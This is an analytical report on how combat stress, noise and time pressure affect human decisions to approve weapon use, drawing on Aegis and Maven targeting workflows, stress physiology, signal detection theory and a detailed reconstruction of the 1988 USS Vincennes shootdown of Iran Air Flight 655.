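# How combat stress and time pressure affect human decisions to approve weapon use

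## What a weapons supervisor decides, and what acute stress is

Many modern weapon systems can find a possible target, track it and calculate how to hit it, but leave the decision to fire to a person. That person is the supervisor, who monitors a weapon or targeting system and may approve, refuse or stop an attack. The supervisor receives a target nomination, which is a proposal from a colleague or a machine to attack a particular object or person. The supervisor's answer is the approval decision. It must be made within the decision window, which opens when somebody learns of a possible target and closes at the last moment an answer can still take effect. The window may last days or a few seconds, and the supervisor may be under attack during that time.

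Psychologists have long studied how danger, noise and short deadlines affect judgement, but seldom in weapons supervisors. How far their findings apply depends on what the supervisor's job involves, which varies a good deal between settings. Two American examples show the range.

### A ship's air-defence team

A warship's crew directs its defence against aircraft and missiles from the combat information centre, a room of radar consoles and headsets. When radar detects an object, operators estimate its course, speed and height and look for signs of whose it is, such as a transponder reply or an answer to a radio call. A U.S. Navy course for crews of ships with the Aegis weapon system concentrates on four posts in that room, including the Anti-Air Warfare Coordinator and the Tactical Action Officer. The Tactical Action Officer matters most for approval. According to *Division Officer Training*,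 a Navy instruction text, the captain designates this officer in writing, and the officer represents the captain in the use of the ship's weapons. The officer usually has weapons release authority, so either the captain or the Tactical Action Officer may approve weapon use.

In a typical engagement, the Tactical Action Officer announces their intentions to the team, selects a missile and reports the signs of hostile intent to the commander who coordinates air defence for the whole group of ships. A computer projects the target's course to a predicted intercept point, and the officer can release the weapon once that point is within the missile's range. The sequence has no separate step for objections. The captain can overrule the officer, but an operator with doubts has to report them over a busy voice circuit early enough for somebody to act. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes was working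 in a room of this kind when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Physics sets the decision window here. Suppose a ship detects an object at distance R, closing at speed v, and must hit it no nearer than distance r with an interceptor that averages speed u. The object reaches r after (R − r)/v seconds, and the interceptor has to leave r/u seconds before that, so the window is

(R − r)/v − r/u.

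The time available to decide varies widely, as two examples with round numbers chosen only for illustration show. If a crew detects an aircraft at 80 km, approaching at 250 metres a second, and wants to stop it at 15 km with an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second, they have about four minutes to decide. If a missile appears at 25 km, approaching at 300 metres a second, and the same interceptor must stop it by 5 km, they have about one minute, which must also cover identification, radio warnings and any discussion. Crews can have even less time in combat. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, a report on the Red Sea fighting against Yemen's Houthi militia, describes destroyer crews who often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what, and Task & Purpose gives the same account of the crew of the USS Carney.

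When an attack would leave too little time to decide, the crew can approve weapon use in advance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) point out in *Beyond Targeting* that Aegis and the land-based Patriot have been able since the 1980s to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activate that mode. By activating it, the operators approve engagement of a whole class of future targets, and during the attack they can only choose whether to stop it.

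### A targeting cell with a machine-made list

The second setting is a headquarters on land. The best documented case is the Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite, drone and other sensor data on one map and uses image recognition to flag possible targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) follows its development by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which rehearses the whole targeting sequence in exercises. Staff find potential targets, identify and locate them, remove any that are not lawful, rank the rest by priority, assign them to firing units and fire. The software passes each request to the chain of command for approval. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same process from the user's point of view. A yellow box marks a detected object on the screen. The user selects it, compares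 nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result.

Who may approve a strike depends on the target. A former Navy lawyer who advised commanders on air strikes between 2006 and 2016 writes in Lawfare that the likely harm to civilians can move the decision to a more senior officer, and POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* notes that some targets need the approval of the President or the Secretary of Defense. There are also more opportunities to object than on the ship. An analyst can reject the software's label, and a military lawyer can advise against the strike, though the commander decides. Targeting doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) calls for checking target lists against a no-strike list, and an earlier instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) gives a method for estimating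 collateral damage before a strike.

The organisation largely chooses how much time a supervisor has to decide. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that planned American air strikes run on a cycle with 72 hours of lead time, in which staff develop and nominate targets, match weapons and aircraft to them and issue the orders. Dynamic strikes, against targets that turn up during operations, allow minutes or hours, because a vehicle may drive off or a person may leave a building. In both cases, the time for each decision also depends on how many others are waiting. Probasco reports that the corps ran its cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for a comparable cell in Iraq in 2003, and that army leaders want to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If one person had to approve them all, each decision would get 3.6 seconds. If they were spread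 evenly over 20 people working separately, each would get 72 seconds. The comparison with Iraq is based on efficiency in exercises and does not include an error rate.

Sources disagree about whether people can still check what they approve at such a pace. CSIS holds that the software speeds up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. Defense One (2026) draws the opposite lesson from an accidental American strike on a girls' school during the war with Iran. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and that a fence had separated it from the base for about a decade. An outdated record can mislead a slow reviewer too, so the case does not by itself show that speed was to blame, but it does show how much an approver depends on earlier steps. US policy requires humans to select all targets, and the admiral in charge of American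 forces in the region has said publicly that humans will always make the final decision, but neither commitment specifies how long they should have to make it.

### Acute stress and its two speeds

Acute stress is a short-lived response of body and mind to a present threat or demand. Fatigue and the strain that builds up over months of a hard posting are separate conditions with different effects. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024) gives the common definition of stress as a reaction to a threat or demand that exceeds the organism's perceived ability to cope. Two officers at neighbouring consoles may therefore face the same radar track and be in different states, depending on whether they feel able to cope. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of ambulance crews, summarises earlier work in which people who judged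 their resources sufficient treated a hard situation as a challenge and could become more attentive, while those who judged them insufficient tended to have worse working memory and recall. It also cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication and overall performance got worse.

The body responds along two routes. In the fast one, the sympathetic nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline. Within seconds, heart rate and blood pressure rise, the pupils widen and alertness increases. In the slow one, the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands above the kidneys to release cortisol. *Salivary alpha-amylase over cortisol ratio as a longitudinal indicator of work stress* puts the cortisol peak 15 to 30 minutes after the response begins,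 about 14 minutes after the fast route peaks. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, report that cortisol in saliva peaks 30 to 60 minutes after the event. By either estimate, cortisol peaks long after a missile has hit or missed.

Some of cortisol's effects begin within minutes, while others, which work by switching genes on and off, take about an hour. *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (Krugers and Joëls, 2025) describes two phases of the stress response. In the first quarter of an hour, vigilance rises, attention fixes on whatever stands out and habit tends to replace deliberate thought. More than an hour after the stressor, the balance shifts towards flexible, goal-directed choice. The review rests mainly on experiments with male animals, with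 supporting work in humans, so these times are only a guide. If they are roughly right, an air-defence engagement begins and ends within the first phase. A shift in a targeting cell lasts for hours, and one alarming target nomination may arrive while the body is still responding to the previous one.

### Four stressors, and which of them reach a remote supervisor

Stress is a person's response to a stressor. Four stressors recur in weapons work. Threat is the prospect of being injured or killed. Noise is sound that intrudes on the task, such as gunfire, alarms or several voices in one headset. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) defines time pressure as the urgency of having to decide within a limited period, and treats stress as something this urgency can induce. High stakes are the consequences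 of being wrong, which may fall entirely on other people. The four often occur together, but not always, and a finding about one does not automatically apply to another.

The ship's team can face all four stressors at once, since the missile on the screen may be heading for them. A supervisor far from the fighting still faces time pressure and high stakes but normally escapes physical threat and battle noise, though an enemy can strike a headquarters too. Drone crews are the closest group to these remote supervisors that researchers have measured. *Stress Profile in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crewmembers During 2 h Operating Mission* found that anxiety rose in serving crews, as did skin conductance and a salivary enzyme, both markers of the fast stress response. The two markers rose above baseline more in pilots than in sensor operators. In a flight simulator, where nobody was in danger, *Effect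 of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mission Difficulty Level* recorded stronger sympathetic activation as missions became harder. Researchers can't identify the cause from such an increase alone, and mental effort produces some of it. High stakes plausibly contribute too, judging by what operators report. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* describes crews who select targets and carry out strikes as burdened by guilt over killing and anxiety about collateral damage in a way that crews who only watch are not.

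### How researchers produce stress

Researchers cannot ethically shoot at volunteers, so experiments use substitutes. The threat of electric shock comes fairly close to physical threat. Cantelon and colleagues fitted 79 male soldiers with a belt that could shock the torso. The soldiers stood in a virtual-reality display with a rifle and decided whether approaching figures were enemies. Mistakes brought a shock in one session, to simulate return fire, and a harmless vibration in the other. Heart rate during the shooting task averaged about 90 beats a minute in the shock session and 83 in the vibration session. Cortisol did not differ between the sessions, nor did reported anxiety, which stayed in the range classified as low or none. The researchers had set the shocks one level below a limit each soldier chose beforehand, and they suspect that tying shocks to errors also made them too predictable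 to cause much fear.

Some exercises add a moving opponent who fires marking cartridges that sting on impact, which gives participants a reason to take cover. They still know that the pain will be brief and that everyone will survive.

Social-evaluation tests cause stress through embarrassment. Giles, Mahoney and colleagues (2014), in *Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response*, call the Trier Social Stress Test the most common way of inducing psychosocial stress in a laboratory. In the version described in *The effects of a psychological intervention directed at optimizing immune function*, the participant has five minutes to prepare a talk about a dream job, gives it for five minutes to a camera and a jury of two who offer no feedback, and then counts backwards from 1965 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. This reliably raises cortisol, which the shock belt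 did not. The test involves no physical danger and no weapon. It also lasts about 15 minutes, while adrenaline acts in seconds, so researchers have trouble separating the adrenaline response from the cortisol response, according to *Interoception and stress*. People who do a decision task after the test may therefore be in a later bodily state than an officer one minute into an attack. Sarmiento and colleagues list studies that combined this test with the same gambling task and got different results, with stress making people take more risks, fewer risks, or neither.

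Deadlines are the simplest way to create stress in an experiment, because the experimenter can control the time allowed to the second without changing anything else. They may also be the most realistic method for studying a remote supervisor. But no method reproduces the consequences of a real decision. Cantelon and colleagues note that in most laboratory work on uncertain visual decisions, participants stood to gain or lose at most small sums of money. Real operations also involve lost sleep, heat and dehydration, which laboratories deliberately exclude to isolate the effect of stress.

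### Telling ability from readiness

Suppose a stressed person shoots more of the non-threats. They may have become worse at telling threats from non-threats, or they may see the difference as well as before and have become readier to shoot. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates the two with a pair of numbers. Let H be the hit rate, the share of real threats that the person calls threats, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of non-threats that they call threats. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

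d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells threats from non-threats, regardless of how ready they are to say "threat". A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, and 3 is close to perfect. The decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person requires before saying "threat". A c of 0 means they lean neither way, and a negative c means they lean towards shooting.

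The formulas follow from a simple model. Each object gives the observer an impression of threat whose strength varies from case to case, following a bell curve. The curve for non-threats centres on 0 and the curve for threats on d′, with equal spread, and the observer says "threat" whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off k. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives d′. Adding them and multiplying by −1/2 gives c = k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves.

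The soldiers with the belt, for example, told friend from enemy by camouflage pattern, and the experimenters had blurred some of the patterns by blending the two. In the session without shocks, the average hit rate was 0.64 and the false-alarm rate 0.11 with clear patterns, compared with 0.81 and 0.29 with blurred ones. From these group averages, d′ was about 1.6 for clear patterns and 1.4 for blurred ones, a modest loss. The criterion moved much further, from about 0.43 to −0.16, so blurring mainly made the soldiers readier to fire.

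The best value of c depends on how common threats are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If two of 100 radar contacts are hostile, a supervisor with the rates for clear patterns would, on average, stop 1.3 of the two and fire on 11 harmless contacts. With the rates for blurred patterns, the supervisor would stop 1.6 and fire on 28 harmless contacts.

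## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. Captain Will Rogers and the men advising him believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the ship's computers had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil airway.

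The case is unusually valuable because magnetic tapes from the ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft's position and height second by second, along with many of the buttons that operators pressed. Investigators could therefore compare what the crew believed with what their equipment showed. The main account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements. All three thought Rogers had made the right decision given what he knew, but they disagreed about which of the crew's mistakes had mattered.

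### What the crew expected to see

The Vincennes arrived in the region in May 1988, late in the Iran-Iraq War. Both countries were attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. Crowe recalled that commanders afterwards received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Standing orders for the force said "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack" and warned that a suicide attacker might behave normally until the last moment. Ships labelled every aircraft that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules still required positive identification before firing, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent.

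After the USS Stark failed to stop a real attack, the Navy changed its policy so that captains needed less evidence of a threat before they fired. In signal detection theory, this is called lowering the decision criterion, and it produces more false alarms even when a crew is calm. This complicates any attempt to blame stress for the shootdown of Flight 655.

Intelligence also gave the crew reason to expect an attack. At least one F-14 had moved to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a sea battle on 18 April. Headquarters expected Iranian attacks around the 4 July holiday. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, although more than 1,000 airline flights crossed the area every week. Crews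 had learned from experience that the aircraft they challenged were usually military.

The Navy rated Vincennes at its highest level of readiness, but the ship had never been in combat, had sailed at short notice, and had missed two of the usual exercises for the Gulf.

### Seven minutes and eight seconds

Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. At about 06:15 GMT, an Iranian gunboat fired at Vincennes's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery approached the Iranian boats at high speed, and two of the boats turned towards them. At 06:43 the American ships opened fire with permission from headquarters. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement.

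At 06:50 the forward gun jammed with a round in the chamber. The Tactical Action Officer ordered 30 degrees of rudder at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. The ship heeled sharply, and books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the combat information centre. The crew could hear the guns, and the lights in the large displays flickered. Rogers regarded the boats as the nearest danger, which Fogarty's report called the "wolf closest to the sled". He kept his own display on them and followed the air picture by listening to his officers.

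Several more stations had joined an internal voice circuit on the Vincennes that was meant for the warfare coordinators. The circuit grew so degraded that the crew had to switch between it and a second one, and operators did not always use the standard calling procedure. Roberts (1992) notes in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that the ship did not record its internal voice traffic. Everything known about what the operators said on that circuit therefore comes from their memories.

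The table sets the main events beside the range and altitude on the tapes. Ranges are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Range | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway at Bandar Abbas |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | Vincennes tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
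| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | USS Sides sends the last civil-channel warning |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

Fogarty found that 7 minutes 8 seconds passed between detection and intercept, and that Rogers decided about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. Crist thought the decision window was less than a minute, because Rogers did not have to decide until the aircraft came within about ten miles. Inside that distance, the ship's defensive missiles became less likely to hit, and an attacker with Maverick missiles could already have fired.

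#### How the airliner became an F-14

The misidentification began with a transponder, the device that answers a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight. But the identification supervisor on Vincennes announced a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

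Fogarty traced the likely cause of the Mode II reading to how the supervisor's equipment worked. The supervisor selected the aircraft as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the range gate, which sets the distance from which the device accepts replies, had to be moved by hand and stayed over the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have replied, and the supervisor would have attributed the reply to Flight 655. Crist found this plausible, though nobody could verify the source of the signal. The ship's main system never held a Mode II reply for the airliner.

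A calm operator could have made this mistake, because the equipment gave no warning that the gate and the symbol had separated. Pressure may have made the Vincennes operator less likely to catch it. He had checked the airline timetable when the aircraft first appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Several men also thought they had heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14, but the operator there denied it.

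At 06:51 an officer jumped up and told Rogers "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. In the same minute the captain's air-defence adviser told headquarters in Bahrain that an F-14 was closing and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles. The admiral there agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he relied on Vincennes's description of the aircraft when he approved the attack.

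#### The reports of descent

Rogers did not fire at 20 miles. He noticed that the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter, and he waited for more than a minute.

The range and altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed details of air contacts to the team, began to report that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. He later testified that he took "every open spot" on the circuit to stop his superiors from forgetting the aircraft while they fought the boats. By the end he was shouting. The captain's air-defence adviser repeated the reports to Rogers without looking at the read-out on his own console, which would have shown a climb. He told the inquiry that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The investigators estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the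 first report of descent and the decision to fire.

The tapes also recorded trouble with the controls. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator pressed "engage" four times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator requested radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times before the coordinator completed the authorisation. This is the best direct evidence of poor performance in the last two minutes because it does not depend on anyone's memory, but it does not show the cause. According to Crist, the coordinator was also inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training.

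### The diagnosis of stress

Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps because the witnesses' accounts conflicted with the tapes. They reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed on 19 July and had at most nine days before he signed his report on 28 July. Drawing heavily on their analysis, he wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Task fixation means concentrating on one job and neglecting others.

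In Fogarty's opinion, the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor were both convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 once the supervisor had announced the Mode II reply. The coordinator then appeared to have distorted the information he passed on, in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", and the phrase became the usual name for what had gone wrong on Vincennes. It describes a form of early commitment in which a person unconsciously fits incoming data to a situation they already expect.

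Crist's endorsement also quotes the experts' view that, because the coordinator had no doubt the aircraft was an F-14, "the mind may reject incongruent data" and misperceive what does not fit. Crist listed fatigue as a cause alongside combat operations, stress and tension, so even the original diagnosis did not rest on acute stress alone.

The evidence for the role of stress was indirect, because nobody had measured heart rates or hormone levels. The experts relied on discrepancies between the tapes and the testimony, the witnesses' descriptions of the room, and the coordinator's own account of his agitation. From these they inferred that he had distorted the data and that stress had helped cause the distortion. The two inferences need separate support, because calm people also misread data that contradict their expectations.

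Fogarty's report also contains a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his screen. At 06:54 the range was 12 miles and the altitude 12,370 feet. If he counted down "twelve, eleven, ten" as the aircraft approached, he could easily have sounded as if he were describing a dive.

The coordinator testified that he reported falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The airliner was 12 miles away as 06:54 began and, at its recorded speed, covered a nautical mile in about nine and a half seconds, so it would have passed 11 miles at about the moment Rogers turned the key. Crowe placed the first report earlier, between 15 and 12 miles, which fits the estimate of 20 to 30 seconds. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports of descent came too late to influence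 the decision.

Some of the other reports of descent may be errors of memory. Several operators recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or before firing. Fogarty concluded that one of them, an air controller supervisor, was remembering the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreck fell towards the sea. Another man said he hadn't been able to get the same figure out of his mind. These witnesses may have seen a real descent and, after a horrifying event, misremembered it as happening before the launch. If so, their reports are weak evidence of how well they perceived the screen beforehand.

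A second medical opinion casts doubt on stress as the explanation. It came from a Navy medical team that spent three days with the captain and crew, and Roberts quotes it from a book by Rogers. The team accepted that an expectant state of mind can lead to misreading, but called it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would share the same distortion. Roberts treats this team as the one that advised Fogarty, which is doubtful because the team left on 7 August, after Fogarty had submitted his report. The team's argument assumes that the five reached their beliefs independently, but they had been hearing one another's reports over shared circuits. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the three watchstanders who supported the coordinator had formed their view independently.

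In October 1988, five psychologists told Congress on behalf of the American Psychological Association that predictable failures of judgement under intense stress, compounded by complex technology, had contributed to the shootdown. According to Roberts, they based this on reading the Fogarty report and its endorsements. They interpreted existing evidence and added no new observations of the crew.

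### Crowe's argument that the errors did not decide the outcome

Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes and asked whether any of them was critical. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have been obliged to treat it the same way. Rogers would have learned little from the absence of a Mode II reply, because an attacker can send a civil code or none, as Iranian fighters had done on 18 April. The altitude error puzzled Crowe most, but he noted that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He thought the reports of descent were unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision to fire.

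He blamed the circumstances instead. By his account, the ship was fighting Iranian boats when an aircraft took off from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship, emitted no signal that could identify it and did not respond to warnings. Rogers had very little time and good reason to connect the aircraft with the battle.

This argument is weaker because it considers the errors one at a time. Correcting any single error might not have changed the result, but correcting all of them would have left Rogers with a climbing aircraft that was sending a civil code in a civil airway. Fogarty himself wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the information in the ship's computers. He also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Crist thought the adviser's final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

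Rogers already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away, but he held his fire, which suggests that the identification alone was not enough to make him shoot. He then heard that the aircraft was descending, and it came so close that he had little room left to wait. Either could have led him to fire. Analysts cannot separate the two influences using the tapes, partly because they could not recover the actions at the consoles used by the captain and his closest advisers.

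Crowe's view separates the false report of descent from the order to fire, two events that accounts of the case often merge. The distinction matters for the study of stress because stress could have caused the false report without causing the order. If Crowe was right, the order resulted mainly from the short decision window and the rules, and an accurate report from the coordinator would not have saved the airliner.

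### Explanations that compete with stress

#### Two aircraft and one number

Rogers never accepted stress as the explanation. He cooperated with Dotterway (1992), who compared the witnesses' memories with the recorded data in a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, and concluded that the crew had confused two aircraft.

On this account, the confusion arose from the track numbers that the Navy's computers assign to contacts. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The nearby frigate USS Sides was tracking it as 4131, and the system matched the two tracks and kept 4131. A few minutes later the British ship HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. As Roberts summarises the thesis, this aircraft was an American A-6 that was descending. Operators who called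 up 4474 for the airliner would have seen the A-6's descent.

One detail in the official record supports this. Two witnesses, and the ship's message after the event, gave the aircraft's speed as about 445 or 450 knots. The tapes show that Flight 655 never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit, while track 4474 was moving at 448. But they show only one operator selecting 4474, for five seconds, and the track disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, before the reports of descent are supposed to have begun. The tactical information coordinator remembered that the number had changed. Fogarty also found that no two aircraft had carried the same number at the same time, though this does not rule out an operator typing in the old one.

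Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than the inquiry had found. Her thesis relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the conclusion, and Roberts was her principal adviser, so the two works are not independent. The theory also still leaves a role for time pressure. Roberts reports that a track coordinator would normally have noticed and resolved the conflict between the track numbers, but that about 180 seconds was too little time to do so.

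#### Displays

The large screens in front of Rogers and his advisers could not show altitude in real time. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number from a small text panel, remember it and compare it with a later one. Radar did not show an aircraft's size, so an Airbus and a fighter looked the same. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the transponder's range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the words "ascending" or "descending" displayed, and he thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

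These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the finding that Aegis had worked excellently. The sensors had collected accurate data, but the system left tired, busy people to work out the one trend that might have changed their minds. Stress and display design both help explain the error, because a task that requires memory and comparison is easier to get wrong under pressure.

#### The organisation of the team

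Rogers had rearranged his crew for the Gulf. He put his most trusted air-defence officer beside him to advise on the air battle and speak to headquarters by radio. In Fogarty's judgement, the officer who would normally have coordinated the ship's air defence became largely a console operator. Fogarty found that the adviser's additional duties made him less able to assess the aircraft independently. Crist added that weakening the coordinator's role removed a check on the operators' reports.

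Fogarty thought that the tactical information coordinator regarded the anti-air warfare coordinator as inexperienced and weak and took on a leading role himself, and that everyone accepted his reports. One petty officer's error could therefore reach the captain through a senior officer whose confidence made it more convincing.

Military leaders disagreed about whether to blame anyone for this. Crist issued an administrative letter of censure to one officer. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, arguing that the officer was not culpable and that such letters were supposed to be private. Papers published by the Department of Defense show that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed with Crowe.

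#### Rules and warnings

Vincennes sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civil one, and USS Sides sent a fourth on the civil frequency. Rogers counted the silence as evidence of hostility, but it was weak evidence. Ships arriving in the Gulf were told that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not monitoring the civil distress frequency, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. An ordinary airliner would have had no equipment to detect the ship's fire-control radar locking on.

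An innocent airliner and an attacking fighter were therefore about equally likely to stay silent and keep coming, so this behavior should barely have changed anyone's estimate of which one was approaching. Yet Rogers, Fogarty and Crowe all listed the lack of response among the reasons for firing. This error came from the procedure, so the crew would have faced it even on a day without combat.

#### The captain's conduct

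In July 1992 the journalist John Barry and the retired Marine officer Roger Charles published a much harsher account in Newsweek. According to Roberts's summary, they described an overeager captain and a panicked crew, reported that some in the Navy called the ship a "Robo-cruiser" looking for trouble, and accused the Navy of a cover-up. They also explained the shootdown as scenario fulfilment.

The record partly supports this charge. Vincennes entered Iranian waters during a fight that Rogers had asked permission to start. But he also let the aircraft come well inside the range at which he had said he would fire, which Fogarty took as a sign that he understood the consequences. Rogers could have been hasty in attacking the boats and still shown restraint towards the aircraft. If the critics were right about the boats, his earlier choice created the noise, danger and divided attention that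 his crew then worked under.

### The view from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. At 06:48 the Sides' Tactical Action Officer ordered a fire-control radar to lock on. At 06:51 one of the frigate's operators read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode III code, and judged that it was the regular Iran Air flight. Another man recalled that he and a colleague had reported this to the Tactical Action Officer, who did not remember hearing it. By 06:53 a man in the frigate's combat information centre could hear growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

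The captain of Sides noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, decided that it was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He considered how close the first aircraft would pass to his ship, the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and what had happened in the past. This reasoning would also have applied to a fighter, so his decision does not show that lower stress helped him recognise an airliner. The correct identification by operators on Sides may never have reached the officer who needed it.

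The frigate Sides is the closest this case has to a comparison group. Its crew was not in the gun battle and had correct altitude data, and some of them identified the flight. But the aircraft was not heading for Sides, the frigate had different equipment, and its captain did not have to decide whether to fire. Any of these differences could account for the calmer judgement. Vincennes faced threat, noise, time pressure and high stakes at the same time, so comparing the two ships cannot show which of these impaired its crew's judgement.

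The shootdown shows that a trained crew can act on a belief that contradicts accurate data on its own screens, and that several experienced people can pass the mistake upwards without checking it. A single decision cannot show how much stress contributes to such mistakes, because estimating sensitivity or the decision criterion requires hit and false-alarm rates over many decisions. A fair test would present the same radar track to comparable crews with and without the gunfire, the deadline or the confusing display. Fogarty recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress on crews of ships like Vincennes, and a Navy research programme followed.

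## How threat and noise narrow attention to a display

In the last minute before the Vincennes fired, the captain's air-defence adviser did not look at the altitude on his own console before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending. A possible explanation is attentional narrowing, the tendency of people under stress to process central or threatening information at the expense of the rest. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s and still disagree about its cause. They also disagree about how general it is, because stress sometimes makes people easier to distract.

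### Easterbrook's hypothesis

The usual starting point is a 1959 article by the psychologist James Easterbrook. *Norepinephrine ignites local hotspots of neuronal excitation* (Mather, Clewett and colleagues, 2015) says he became interested after a rough skydiving landing, when his sense of space and time shrank and then slowly expanded again. He hypothesized that as arousal (heightened activation in body and mind) rises, people use fewer cues, the pieces of information they could use in a task. Irrelevant cues drop out first, so a moderate rise removes distractions and improves performance. If arousal keeps rising once those have gone, relevant cues drop out too, and performance gets worse.

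Suppose a display and headset give an officer ten cues, ranked from most central to most peripheral, and rising arousal cuts the number the officer uses from ten to six and then to three. Keeping a gun pointed at a boat might need only the top two cues. That task gets easier at each step, because the number of useless cues competing for attention falls from eight to four to one. Judging whether an aircraft is hostile might need the top three cues (its range, its course and the label a colleague has given it) and the fifth, its change in altitude. This task also gets easier when the officer goes from ten cues to six, but at three the officer no longer knows whether the aircraft is climbing.

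The same amount of arousal can therefore improve performance on a simple task and worsen it on a complex one. In *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, Sørensen and Barratt (2014) connect the hypothesis with the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 rule that performance is best at moderate arousal.

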